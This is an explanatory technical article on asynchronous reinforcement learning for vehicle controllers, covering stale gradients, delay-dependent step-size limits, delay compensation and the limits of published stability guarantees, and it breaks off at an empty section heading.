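# Asynchronous reinforcement learning for safety-critical controllers: stale updates, guarantees and verification

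## What is asynchronous reinforcement learning, and what becomes stale?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher scores. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots and vehicles, often on many machines at once. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, those machines collect experience, compute updates and change the controller without waiting for each other. This makes training faster, but a machine often works from outdated information. For a controller that steers a car, it matters which information is outdated and by how much.

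### A car that learns to keep its lane

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) had a small electric car learn lane following from scratch on a 250-metre stretch of private road. Ten times a second, a neural network received the image from one camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and output a steering command and a target speed. That network is the *policy*, usually written $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters.

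The *reward* is the score after each step. The choice of reward matters because training optimises only this score. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed and ended the episode when the safety driver took over, so a policy received more reward the further it drove. Other rewards depend directly on the car's position. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) includes a penalty equal to the squared distance from the centreline, and *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025) includes a reward that falls linearly with that distance.

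Training maximises the *return*, the sum of future rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state under the current policy. On the 250-metre road, it corresponds to the average distance before an intervention. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If the car is 40 cm left of the centreline, a slight right turn has a positive advantage and a left turn has a negative one.

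The *policy gradient* turns this into a direction for the parameters. With $J(\theta)$ for the expected return,

$$\nabla J(\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

and each update moves $\theta$ a little way along an estimate of it, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat g$, with step size $\eta$. Good actions become more likely and bad ones less so.

The true advantage is unknown, so *actor-critic* methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate values. If the reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds the value of the current state, the action went better than expected. Kendall and colleagues used a related method, deep deterministic policy gradients, in which the policy outputs a single command instead of probabilities and the critic scores that command. Their best version drove the whole road without intervention after 11 episodes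 and 15 minutes of training.

### The synchronous loop

That car was trained synchronously. It drove until the safety driver took over. The on-board computer then made 250 optimisation steps, which took about 25 seconds, while the driver needed about 10 seconds to put the car back in the middle of the lane. The next episode started, with the new policy, only after both had finished. The car therefore stood idle for perhaps 15 seconds per episode, which hardly matters for one car.

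Asynchrony matters when many machines collect data at once. Suppose twenty cars must all finish a drive before the policy changes, and nineteen need 30 seconds while one needs 90. Nineteen cars then stand still for a minute in every round, and the fleet uses only 37% of its available driving time.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) measured this kind of loss on simulated 3D tasks in *IMPALA*. A synchronous system that advanced all its environments in lockstep processed 13,000 frames a second on one task, but only 5,500 on a second task whose episodes varied in length and restarted slowly. Their asynchronous system reached 21,000 and 24,000 on the same number of processors. Lockstep is the worst case. Without a graphics processor, a synchronous variant that waited only after every few steps processed 17,500 frames a second on the second task, against 20,500 for the asynchronous system.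 On a single machine, then, much of the gain comes from waiting less often, and a smaller part from not waiting at all.

### Workers that send gradients, actors that send experience

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as a parallel implementation of advantage actor-critic. An earlier system, Gorila, had spread asynchronous training over 130 machines. A3C ran on one, usually with 16 threads. Each thread, or worker, had its own copy of the environment and repeated four steps:

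1. Copy the shared parameters $\theta$ into a local set $\theta'$.
2. Act with the local copy, for up to five actions in the game experiments.
3. Work backwards through the rewards, starting from the critic's value for the last state, and compute a gradient at $\theta'$.
4. Apply that gradient to the shared parameters, without locking them and regardless of what the other workers have changed since step 1.

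Staleness enters in the fourth step. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Asynchronous Advantage Actor-critic*, number the updates to the shared parameters with a counter $k$ and write $\tau_k$ for the delay, the number of updates that landed between copying and applying. In simplified form, A3C performs

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,\hat g(\theta_{k-\tau_k}).$$

If 16 equally fast workers take turns, the other 15 each update the parameters between the time one worker reads them and the time it applies its own update, so the delay $\tau_k$ is 15. Shen and colleagues note that in practice the delay usually grows in proportion to the number of workers.

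This did little visible harm in the experiments of Mnih and colleagues. A3C reached a reference score 12.5 times as fast with 16 threads as with one, averaged over seven Atari games. In a car-racing simulator, it reached roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score in about 12 hours. But these were games, where a car that leaves the track loses points and starts again.

Two years later, IMPALA moved all gradient computation and policy updates from the workers to a separate *learner*. The workers became *actors*, processes that only run a copy of the policy to gather experience. (In "actor-critic", the actor is the policy itself.) Each actor repeatedly fetched the latest policy, ran it for a fixed number of steps, and queued a record of the states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that its copy had assigned to the actions. The learner took batches from the queue and updated the policy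 continuously.

This suited graphics processors, which work best on large batches. Espeholt and colleagues reported processing 250,000 frames a second with 500 processor cores, over 30 times the rate of single-machine A3C. On a suite of 30 simulated tasks, IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach the performance that A3C approached after seven and a half days.

However, the learner may update the policy several times after an actor fetches its copy and before the learner reaches the resulting record. The copy that produced the data is the *behaviour policy*, and its difference from the policy now under training is the *policy lag*. Espeholt and colleagues point to GA3C, a 2016 version of A3C for graphics processors, in which the gap between acting and learning made training unstable. IMPALA corrects for the lag with V-trace, which reweights old experience using the recorded probabilities.

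*Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) divides policy lag into two kinds. Backward lag is present before the learner starts on a batch, because older policies produced the data. Forward lag builds up as the learner makes successive updates on the same batch, and it occurs even without asynchrony. Synchronous systems can also learn from old data, as the lane-following car did from a stored buffer of past drives. Asynchrony adds lag that depends on the speed of machines and networks, which the designer only partly controls. Honari and colleagues still call asynchronous learning a necessity in real-time robotics, on mobile devices and in the training of large language models, where learning and acting have to overlap.

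### What exactly is old?

Take an invented car that works like an A3C worker, in a fleet that updates the shared policy every two and a half seconds.

| Time | Event | What is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The car copies policy version 100 and sets off | Nothing |
| 1.0 s | The camera takes a picture; the shared policy is still at version 100 | Nothing |
| 1.1 s | The steering command from that picture takes effect | The observation, by 0.1 s |
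| 20.0 s | The drive ends; the shared policy is at version 108 | The driving data, by 8 updates |
| 23.0 s | The car finishes a gradient at version 100 and applies it to version 109 | The gradient, by 9 updates |

In A3C, a single delay therefore produces both a *stale gradient* and data from an old policy, as Shen and colleagues point out. The data and the gradient match because both come from version 100, but the update is applied to a later version. In the IMPALA design, the car would instead send its record to the learner, which would compute the gradient at version 109. That gradient would be current, but the data would still describe how version 100 drove. The two designs therefore need different remedies, and a proof about one does not automatically cover the other.

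*Observation delay* is a different kind of staleness, measured in seconds from sensing the world to the moment the resulting action takes effect. The car moves in the meantime. At ten decisions a second, a command is still in force a tenth of a second after the image it was based on. Kendall and colleagues capped their car at 10 km/h, so it travelled at most 28 cm in that time. At 100 km/h it would travel 2.8 metres, which is more than enough to matter when keeping to a lane.

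Once engineers freeze the policy and put it into service, training stops, so the delays in gradients and training data disappear, though any damage they did stays in the parameters. Observation delay remains because the car's camera, computer and steering motor still take time to respond. If the fleet keeps learning in service, all of these delays persist, and some vehicles will also be driving with a version of the policy that the learner has since replaced.

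### What a guarantee can mean

Papers in this field often claim "stability" and "convergence", but the words do not always have the same meaning. When Mnih and colleagues call their methods stable, they mean that scores do not collapse during training. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025), a simulation study of lane keeping on slippery roads, measures stability as the standard deviation of the car's lateral error. Control engineers use the word in neither sense. For a controller, it helps to distinguish three claims.

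Shen and colleagues prove a convergence result for A3C training. They assume, among other things, that the delay never exceeds a fixed bound. Under these assumptions, the average squared size of the gradient shrinks as updates accumulate, down to an error caused by the critic's imprecision. A gradient near zero means that further updates would barely change the policy, but the theorem doesn't establish where that policy will drive the car.

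*The closed loop is stable.* The closed loop is the car and its controller, each acting on the other. It is stable if the car returns to its target after a disturbance.

A safety limit holds if some quantity stays within bounds. For example, the vehicle in the simulated lane-keeping task of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) must stay within 1.8 metres of the centreline.

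None of these implies either of the others, and a one-line model is enough to see it. Let $y_t$ be the car's offset from the centreline in metres, and let the controller correct a fraction $b$ of it at each step:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-b)\,y_t.$$

The loop is stable when $b$ is between 0 and 2. The limit is still 1.8 metres, and the car starts 1 metre off centre.

- Suppose the reward pays only for forward speed, which in this model does not depend on $b$, and episodes continue even if the car leaves the lane. The gradient with respect to $b$ is then zero everywhere, so training has converged before it starts, at whatever value $b$ happens to have. At $b=2.5$ the car goes from 1 metre on one side to 1.5 on the other and then to 2.25, out of the lane. Convergence gave neither stability nor safety.
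- At $b=2$ the car swings between 1 metre left and 1 metre right for ever. It respects the limit and never settles.
- Now set $b=1$ but move the target to 2.5 metres from the centreline. The car goes straight to its target and stays there, which is perfectly stable and outside the lane. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* builds this conflict in on purpose: the reward there is for tracking a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, so perfect tracking would break the limit.
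- Finally, let $b$ wander between 0.5 and 1.5 from one update to the next, with the target back on the centreline. Every step at least halves the offset, so the car is stable and safe, though training never converges.

The usual way to write a safety limit into the learning problem itself is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from state to state. The constrained version adds a cost $C$ and a limit $d$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow several costs; with one, the problem is

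$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$. As *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the cost can be an indicator, here 1 for each step outside the lane and 0 otherwise, or it can vary with the distance to the boundary.

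The formula does not specify when the limit must hold. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to satisfy it, not just the final one, because a robot arm can injure someone while it is still learning.

The constraint also limits only the average cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same standard form, with the limit on the expected cost. Without discounting, and with $d=1$, a policy satisfies the constraint if it keeps the car in its lane on 99 drives out of 100 and spends 100 steps outside it on the other, because its average cost is exactly 1. At ten steps a second, the car is out of its lane for ten seconds on that drive.

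## How can a late gradient destabilise a controller?

A stale gradient was computed for an earlier version of the policy. If the parameters have since moved past their best setting, it pushes them further past it. A model with one parameter and a fixed delay is enough to work out when these overshoots shrink and when they grow.

### The limit on the step size

Training here minimises a cost instead of maximising a return, which only flips the sign of the update. Close to its minimum, almost any smooth cost looks like a parabola. Let $e$ be the parameter's distance from its best value and $\lambda$ the curvature, meaning the rate at which the slope grows with that distance. The slope at $e$ is then $\lambda e$, and an update that uses a gradient $\tau$ updates old gives

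$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \eta\lambda\, e_{t-\tau}.$$

*DREAM* (Gürbüzbalaban, Rafı and colleagues, 2026) treats the update as a feedback loop in which the parameter determines the gradient and the gradient corrects the parameter. $\eta$ and $\lambda$ matter only through their product, $\eta\lambda$, which is the strength of the correction.

Take $\eta\lambda = 1$. A fresh gradient then removes the whole error in one update. With a gradient one update old and a start at 1, 1, the errors run

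$$1,\ 1,\ 0,\ -1,\ -1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ \dots$$

and never settle. When the error reaches 0, the next gradient to arrive still comes from an error of 1, so it pushes the parameter to $-1$.

To find the limit for any delay, try $e_t = z^t$, which gives

$$z^{\tau+1} - z^{\tau} + \eta\lambda = 0.$$

Errors die out if every root $z$ of this equation has size below 1. That is the case for very small $\eta\lambda$, so the question is when the first root reaches size 1. Such a root has the form $z = e^{i\theta}$ and describes a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. It must satisfy $\eta\lambda = z^\tau(1-z)$, and the right-hand side has size $2\sin(\theta/2)$ and angle $\tau\theta + \theta/2 - \pi/2$. Since $\eta\lambda$ is a positive number, the angle has to be zero, which first happens at $\theta = \pi/(2\tau+1)$. The error therefore shrinks only if

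$$0 < \eta\lambda < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2\tau+1)}\right).$$

*At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2019) derives this threshold for asynchronous training, and *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the same one for a quadratic with noisy gradients.

| Delay τ | Limit on ηλ | Updates per swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
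| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 |

For small angles the sine is nearly equal to the angle, so the limit is close to $\pi/(2\tau+1)$ and falls roughly as $1/\tau$. It falls because, after the parameter reaches its best value, $\tau$ more updates arrive that were computed before it got there. Each moves the parameter by $\eta\lambda$ times an old error, so the total overshoot grows with $\tau\eta\lambda$, and a longer delay needs a proportionally smaller step. The 16 equally fast A3C workers from the previous section have a delay of 15, so their limit is 0.101, about a twentieth of the synchronous limit.

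Experiments agree fairly well with the formula. Yang and colleagues simulated the quadratic with $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$. At a delay of 10, the limit on $\eta$ is 0.149, and the simulation diverged quickly. In a linear regression with 12 parameters, the boundary between convergence and divergence also scaled as $1/\tau$. With many parameters, each direction has its own curvature, and the direction with the highest curvature reaches the limit first.

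Giladi and colleagues trained an image-classifying neural network without delay for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), until it reached a minimum, and then introduced a delay. The largest step size at which the network stayed in that minimum was inversely proportional to the delay $\tau$. Real delays vary from one update to the next. For two random distributions of delays, their numerical calculations gave the same inverse relation with the average delay.

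### A controller that leaves its stabilising set

For an image classifier, divergence means a useless network and wasted computing time. A controller can also lose its grip on the machine, and one number is enough to see how. Suppose a vehicle's offset $x$ grows by 20% per step if nobody steers:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t.$$

The policy is a single number, $k$. The closed loop $x_{t+1} = (1.2-k)\,x_t$ is stable when $1.2-k$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so the stabilising set is $0.2 < k < 2.2$.

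Let each step cost $x^2 + u^2$, which penalises both offset and steering effort. From a start at $x_0 = 1$ the offsets are $(1.2-k)^t$, and their squares form a geometric series, so the total cost is

$$J(k) = \frac{1+k^2}{1-(1.2-k)^2} = \frac{1+k^2}{(k-0.2)(2.2-k)}.$$

Its slope is

$$J'(k) = \frac{2.4k^2 + 1.12k - 2.4}{(k-0.2)^2(2.2-k)^2}.$$

The numerator is zero at the best setting, $k^* \approx 0.794$, where the curvature $\lambda$ is about 7.07. A step size of $\eta = 0.1$ therefore gives $\eta\lambda \approx 0.71$, which is well below the limit of 2 for fresh gradients but above the limit of 0.618 for gradients two updates old.

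Training starts at $k = 0.6$, a stable but weak controller. The slope is $-2.11$, so the first update moves $k$ to $0.6 + 0.211 = 0.811$. With fresh gradients, the next two updates give 0.799 and 0.795, and training is almost finished.

Now three equally fast cars share the work, as in A3C. All three copy $k = 0.6$ and send their gradients in turn. From the third update on, every gradient is two updates old.

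| Update | Gradient computed at | Gradient | New k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | −2.11 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 0.600 | −2.11 | 1.022 |
| 3 | 0.600 | −2.11 | 1.233 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.12 | 1.221 |
| 5 | 1.022 | 1.33 | 1.087 |
| 6 | 1.233 | 2.63 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.221 | 2.55 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 1.087 | 1.70 | 0.400 |
| 9 | 0.824 | 0.21 | 0.379 |
| 10 | 0.569 | −2.71 | 0.650 |
| 11 | 0.400 | −12.16 | 1.866 |
| 12 | 0.379 | −15.38 | 3.404 |

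The three cars send the same correction, and the server applies it three times. That takes $k$ to 1.23, well past the best value of 0.794. The gradients that would bring it back arrive late and keep coming after $k$ has dropped below 0.794, so it falls to 0.38. The cost function there is about six times as steep as at the same distance above the best value, because $k$ is close to the edge at 0.2 where the vehicle stops returning to its lane. Two gradients from this region then push $k$ to 1.87 and then 3.40, outside the stabilising set.

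At $k = 3.40$ the offset is multiplied by $-2.2$ at every step. A car that starts one metre off centre is 2.2 metres off on the other side after one step, and 4.9 metres off on the original side after two.

The server does not detect this immediately, because updates 13 and 14 use gradients that the cars computed at $k = 0.650$ and $k = 1.866$, where the controller was still stable. These updates move $k$ to 3.54 and then to 0.93. Version 14 is stable, so an engineer who checked only that version would miss that any car driving with version 12 or 13 had lost control. Update 15 needs the gradient at $k = 3.40$, which does not exist because the cost there is infinite.

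The same difficulty appears with larger controllers. In *Asynchronous Heterogeneous Linear Quadratic Regulator Design*, Toso, Wang and Anderson (2024) study several similar but not identical linear systems that send gradient estimates to one server. The server updates a shared controller as soon as the fastest few estimates arrive. The controller must stabilise every system, so it must lie in the intersection of their individual stabilising sets. They assume training starts inside this intersection, since the cost is otherwise undefined, and prove convergence for bounded delays and a carefully chosen step size.

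A step size below the limit can still be too large if the controller starts far from the best setting, because the limit applies only to small errors. For $\tau = 2$, the limit is $0.618/7.07 \approx 0.087$. With $\eta = 0.08$ and a start at 0.6, $k$ still swings, and its peaks at updates 4, 14 and 24 grow from 1.121 to 1.135 to 1.149, although the error should shrink according to the formula. The formula uses the curvature at the best setting, but below that setting the cost is steeper than this curvature implies.

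### Smaller steps

The most direct remedy is to shrink the step size as the delay grows. Giladi and colleagues suggest

$$\eta \approx \frac{\pi\,\eta_0}{4(\tau + \tfrac12)},$$

where $\eta_0$ is a step size that worked without delay. For $\tau = 2$ and $\eta_0 = 0.1$ this gives about 0.03. With that step the three cars overshoot only to 0.842, and from the twelfth update on, $k$ stays within 0.005 of its best value.

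With fresh gradients, three updates gave the same accuracy, and one car could have made them in the time of three drives. Three cars make twelve updates in the time of four drives. Asynchrony therefore gained nothing in this example, even though no car was ever idle.

The problem extends beyond this example. Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro (2018), in *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates*, prove that for a large family of gradient methods the number of updates must grow linearly with the delay in the worst case, even on quadratics. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues point out that waiting for each fresh gradient achieves the best possible order. Their setting has exact gradients, whereas in reinforcement learning each gradient is an estimate from a few drives, and much of the training time goes into averaging out the noise. More cars supply more drives,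 and Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues cite a result by Stich and Karimireddy that delay leaves the leading noise term in the convergence bound unchanged. The case for asynchrony is therefore strongest where noise is the main limit on training speed.

The step sizes for which convergence has been proven can be much smaller than the stability limit. Arjevani and colleagues prove a convergence rate for steps up to $1/(20(\tau+1))$ divided by the largest curvature. At $\tau = 2$ this allows $\eta\lambda$ up to 0.017, compared with a stability limit of 0.618. Small steps slow training most when curvature differs a lot between directions, because the steepest direction limits the step size and there is then little movement along the flattest. Yang and colleagues object to dividing the step size by the delay because the steps become very small.

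Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, is the usual remedy for slow progress in flat directions, but it mostly makes matters worse when gradients are delayed. Giladi and colleagues found that higher momentum requires a smaller step for stability. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues prove that the two classical forms, heavy-ball and Nesterov, lose their usual speed-up on quadratics under any fixed positive delay if they update at every iteration. Their variant, DREAM, recovers the speed-up by computing the gradient at a point extrapolated further ahead as the delay grows. The proof covers convex costs, exact gradients and a fixed delay, none of which applies to a neural-network policy learning from noisy drives.

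Giladi and colleagues tested how much accuracy smaller steps save by training image classifiers with a delay of 32. With an unadjusted step, ResNet44's accuracy fell from 90.4% in synchronous large-batch training to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The smaller step raised it to 88.6%, and training for 30% more epochs raised it to 91.7%. VGG11 reached only 61.4% with the smaller step alone, against 84.6% for synchronous training, and needed the extra epochs to catch up. On the larger ImageNet collection, turning off momentum cut the error of asynchronous training from 28.1% to 25.5%, compared with 23.8% for the synchronous baseline. In that test, training failed to converge when the step was scaled by $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ instead of $1/\tau$.

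### Discarding or down-weighting late gradients

Shrinking every step also slows down the updates that happen to be fresh. An alternative is to treat gradients according to their age. *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026) writes asynchronous updates in a general form with a weight on each worker's contribution. With one gradient per worker, it is

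$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \sum_i w_i\, g_i(\theta_{k-\delta_i}),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the delay of worker $i$. A weight that falls with $\delta_i$ plays down old gradients, and a weight of zero discards them. If every gradient is equally late, as with the three cars, down-weighting is just a smaller step under another name. It helps when delays vary, since one slow car then no longer forces small steps on all the others.

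Discarding old gradients reduces the delay. Suppose the server rejects any gradient more than one update old. The first and second cars' gradients pass, but the third's is two updates old, so the server rejects it. Because rejected gradients do not advance the version number, the pattern repeats. The accepted gradients are all at most one update old, so the limit on $\eta\lambda$ rises from 0.618 to 1. With the original step size of 0.1, $k$ now stays between 0.69 and 1.03 and settles.

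Discarding late updates loses a third of all the driving data, always from the same car. If that car were the only one on icy roads, the policy would learn nothing about ice. Workers are often slow because of long episodes or a poor network connection, so a rule based on age can unintentionally bias the training data. *Asynchronous Heavy-Tailed Optimization* (2026) raises a milder form of this objection to down-weighting, that it may overlook useful information in the delayed updates.

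Language-model training uses a similar cut-off for old experience. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a rule called Stale-k admits only records from policies at most $k$ updates behind the learner, and a larger $k$ slowed early learning. This result concerns data from old policies rather than late gradients as such, and training collapse with old-policy data follows its own laws.

### Correcting the gradient for its delay

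Instead of trusting a stale gradient less, the server can estimate what it would be now. The server knows how far the parameters have moved since the worker copied them. If it also knows how the gradient changes with the parameters, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$g(\theta_{\text{now}}) \approx g(\theta_{\text{old}}) + H(\theta_{\text{old}})\,(\theta_{\text{now}} - \theta_{\text{old}}).$$

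Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. If the cost is exactly quadratic, the correction removes the delay's effect on the update.

The correction is rough because the controller's cost is not quadratic. When the second car's gradient arrives, $k$ has moved from 0.6 to 0.811. The stale gradient is $-2.11$ and the true one is 0.12. The curvature at 0.6 is 17.7, so the corrected gradient is $-2.11 + 17.7 \times 0.211 \approx 1.62$. This is closer to the true gradient than the stale value is, but still far off, and it moves $k$ back to 0.649. The estimates improve as the changes in $k$ get smaller. With $\eta = 0.1$ throughout, $k$ stays between 0.6 and 0.811 and comes within 0.005 of its best value at the seventh update, compared with the twelfth for the smaller step.

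For one parameter the Hessian is one number. For a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delay Compensation*, therefore replace it with something the server already has. They square each entry of the gradient, multiply by a constant $c$, and use the result as the diagonal of the Hessian, with zeros elsewhere:

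$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(g + c\; g \odot g \odot (\theta_{\text{now}} - \theta_{\text{old}})\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Workers do no extra computation. The server has to keep one old copy of the parameters per worker, so that it knows how far they have moved. On the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues report better results than both synchronous and ordinary asynchronous training.

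The substitution relies on a property of classifiers. When a network outputs class probabilities and its cost is the usual log-likelihood, the average squared gradient approaches the Hessian as the model approaches the true distribution. Control costs do not have this property in general. In the scalar example at $k = 0.811$, the squared gradient is 0.014 but the curvature is 6.7, so a correction that uses the squared gradient would have almost no effect.

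The correction can also be too small to have an effect. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) tested the method in language-model pretraining, where gradient entries were typically around $10^{-5}$ and parameter changes around $10^{-3}$. Multiplying the squared gradient by the parameter change gives a correction of about $10^{-13}$ before the factor $c$, a hundred-millionth of the gradient. Raising $c$ enough to make the correction noticeable only destabilised training.

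Results from control tasks are fewer. *Asynchronous Federated Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Updates* (2024) reports that its asynchronous policy-gradient method improved performance in four environments of MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robot tasks. In a more directly relevant simulation, researchers trained an autonomous vehicle to follow a sinusoidal path, once with plain asynchronous updates and once with the Taylor correction. Instead of using the squared-gradient shortcut, they had each worker send its Hessian to the server along with its gradient and local parameters. The server then computed the corrected gradient before updating the policy. Both runs used the same random seeds and hyperparameters.

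The corrected run converged after about 1,000 iterations, while the plain run failed to converge within the iteration limit. The researchers also measured how far each gradient was from the one at the server's current parameters. This error started higher with the correction but then fell quickly to zero, whereas without the correction it declined slowly. A straight-line estimate would be expected to do poorly at first, while the parameters are still moving a long way between updates. In the final test, the policy from the corrected run followed the path closely, while the policy from the plain run had learned only a rudimentary feedback law and tracked the path badly.

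This result is encouraging for a vehicle controller, but the comparison is narrow. It included no synchronous run and no asynchronous run with a smaller step size, so the plain version may have failed only because its step was too large for its delay. The description also gives no tracking error in metres. The tracking test used only the policies saved at the last iteration, so it could have missed dangerous earlier ones. In the scalar example, the twelfth and thirteenth versions were dangerous, but the fourteenth would have passed.

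## What do the mathematical guarantees under delay promise?

A guarantee for cars that learn while driving has to cover every version of the controller, not just the last. Most theorems on asynchronous reinforcement learning bound only an average over all of training or the expected quality of the final policy. Toso and colleagues come closest to the guarantee cars need, proving that every version of a shared controller stabilises every system that uses it.

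### A theorem about every version

The vehicle described by one number was a simple case of the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. In general, a vector of state variables follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, the controller is a matrix $K$ with $u_t = -Kx_t$, and the cost $J(K)$ adds up quadratic penalties on state and control effort. Toso and colleagues look for a single $K$ with low average cost across their systems, each with unknown $A$ and $B$.

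Each system estimates its gradient by trial in simulation. It draws a random matrix $U$ of size $r$, measures the cost of $K+U$ and of $K-U$, and multiplies $U$ by the difference, with a scaling factor. If $K+U$ costs more, the next update moves $K$ away from $U$. With the first $b$ estimates to arrive, the server updates the shared controller:

$$K_{n+1} = K_n - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{s=1}^{b} \hat g_s(K_{n-\tau_s}).$$

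An estimate that misses one batch counts in a later one, by which time it is stale.

Besides a stabilising start and a fixed bound $\tau$ on the delay, the theorem needs two assumptions:

- The systems are alike, so that at any given $K$ the squared difference between two systems' gradients is at most $\varepsilon$.
- The random starting states vary in every direction, so that no instability stays hidden.

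The proof then uses two properties of the LQR cost. First, among the controllers the proof covers, the gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as $K$ does, so $L$ serves as the largest curvature. Second, the squared gradient is at least $m$ times the excess cost, the difference between $J(K)$ and that system's best possible cost, so the gradient can be zero only at the best controller.

For a small enough step, each update multiplies a system's expected excess cost by $1-\eta m/4$ and adds at most $4\eta(\varepsilon + L^2r^2)$. The added term arises because the systems differ and the gradients are estimates. The excess cost therefore falls quickly at first, then levels off at a floor that depends on $\varepsilon$ and $r$. Delay does not raise this floor, but it requires smaller steps, and the number of updates needed grows as $\tau^{3/2}$.

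Stability follows by induction. Let $\Delta_0$ be the excess cost at the start, and let $S$ be the set of controllers whose excess cost is at most $c\Delta_0$ on every system, for some constant $c \ge 1$. An unstable controller has infinite cost, so everything in $S$ is stable. Toso and colleagues require both $\varepsilon$ and $L^2r^2$ to be at most $cm\Delta_0/64$. A controller right at the edge of $S$ then moves to an excess cost of at most

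$$c\Delta_0\Big(1-\frac{\eta m}{4}\Big) + 4\eta\cdot\frac{2\,cm\Delta_0}{64} = c\Delta_0\Big(1-\frac{\eta m}{8}\Big),$$

which is back inside. If the systems differ too much, the added term outweighs the reduction and the argument fails.

Toso and colleagues simulated 100 variants of a system with four state variables, made by perturbing the original, with one so slow that its gradients could arrive 20 updates late. The server updated after every 20 estimates and reached a given excess cost in less wall-clock time than a synchronous server. In runs with maximum delays of 1, 3 and 10, the server needed more updates to bring the excess cost below 0.3 when delays were longer, but the final accuracy was no worse. All the curves show the excess cost on the unperturbed system, so they don't show how close any version of the controller came to destabilising one of the other 99.

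### Why the proven step is so small

The step-size condition includes the term

$$\eta L \le \frac{1}{\max\{8\tau,\ \sqrt2\,\tau^{3/2}\}}.$$

The $8\tau$ term is larger up to a delay of 32, and the $\tau^{3/2}$ term is larger beyond that. At a delay of 20, these terms limit $\eta L$ to 0.006, while the delayed quadratic stays stable up to 0.077. At a delay of 100, the limits are 0.0007 and 0.016. Other terms in the condition can lower the proven limit further.

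The extra factor of $\sqrt\tau$ comes from the way the proof bounds how far $K$ has moved since a system copied it. That movement is a sum of up to $\tau$ steps. If they all point the same way, its square is $\tau^2$ times the square of one step. The proof then has to express those past steps through the gradient at the current $K$, and its bound for this costs another factor of $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}\|K_n-K_{n-\tau}\|^2 \le \eta^2\tau^3\cdot O\big(\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(K_n)\|^2\big).$$

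For the movement to stay small compared with the current gradient, $\eta^2\tau^3$ must be small, so $\eta \propto \tau^{-3/2}$. The quadratic doesn't need this argument, because its exact sequence of errors and exact threshold are known. The condition of Toso and colleagues is *sufficient*, so under their assumptions convergence is certain for step sizes below the bound. Larger steps may also work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they converge.

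### Expected cost and a particular run

The proof in the appendix doesn't quite establish that every version in a given training run is stable, which is how an engineer will read "every version is stable". The inequality behind the induction holds for the expected cost, averaged over the random matrices $U$, but the stability proof uses it without the expectation. A bound on an average allows bad individual runs. If the expected excess cost is half the limit that defines $S$, up to half of all runs could still be at or beyond that limit.

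The expected-cost bound does not prove stability, because its derivation already relies on it. The derivation uses the limit $L$ on how fast the gradient changes, which holds between two controllers in $S$, and applies it to $K_n$ and $K_{n+1}$ before showing that $K_{n+1}$ is in $S$. In the scalar example, the slope at a stable setting cannot be used to predict that a long step will land at $k=3.40$, where the cost is infinite. If the expected cost were shown to be finite without assuming stability, then stability would follow, though staying in $S$ would not, because any positive probability of an unstable controller would make the average infinite.

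The gap looks repairable. Costs are finite inside $S$ and $U$ has a fixed size, so each gradient estimate is bounded as long as $K\pm U$ are also stable, and a small enough step then cannot take $K$ out of the stable region. A proof would need to control the accumulated noise and give a probability for the whole run. Estimating gradients on real vehicles would also require a margin around $K$, since the vehicles would drive with $K+U$ and $K-U$ and never with $K$ itself.

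### Stable versions, unstable sequence

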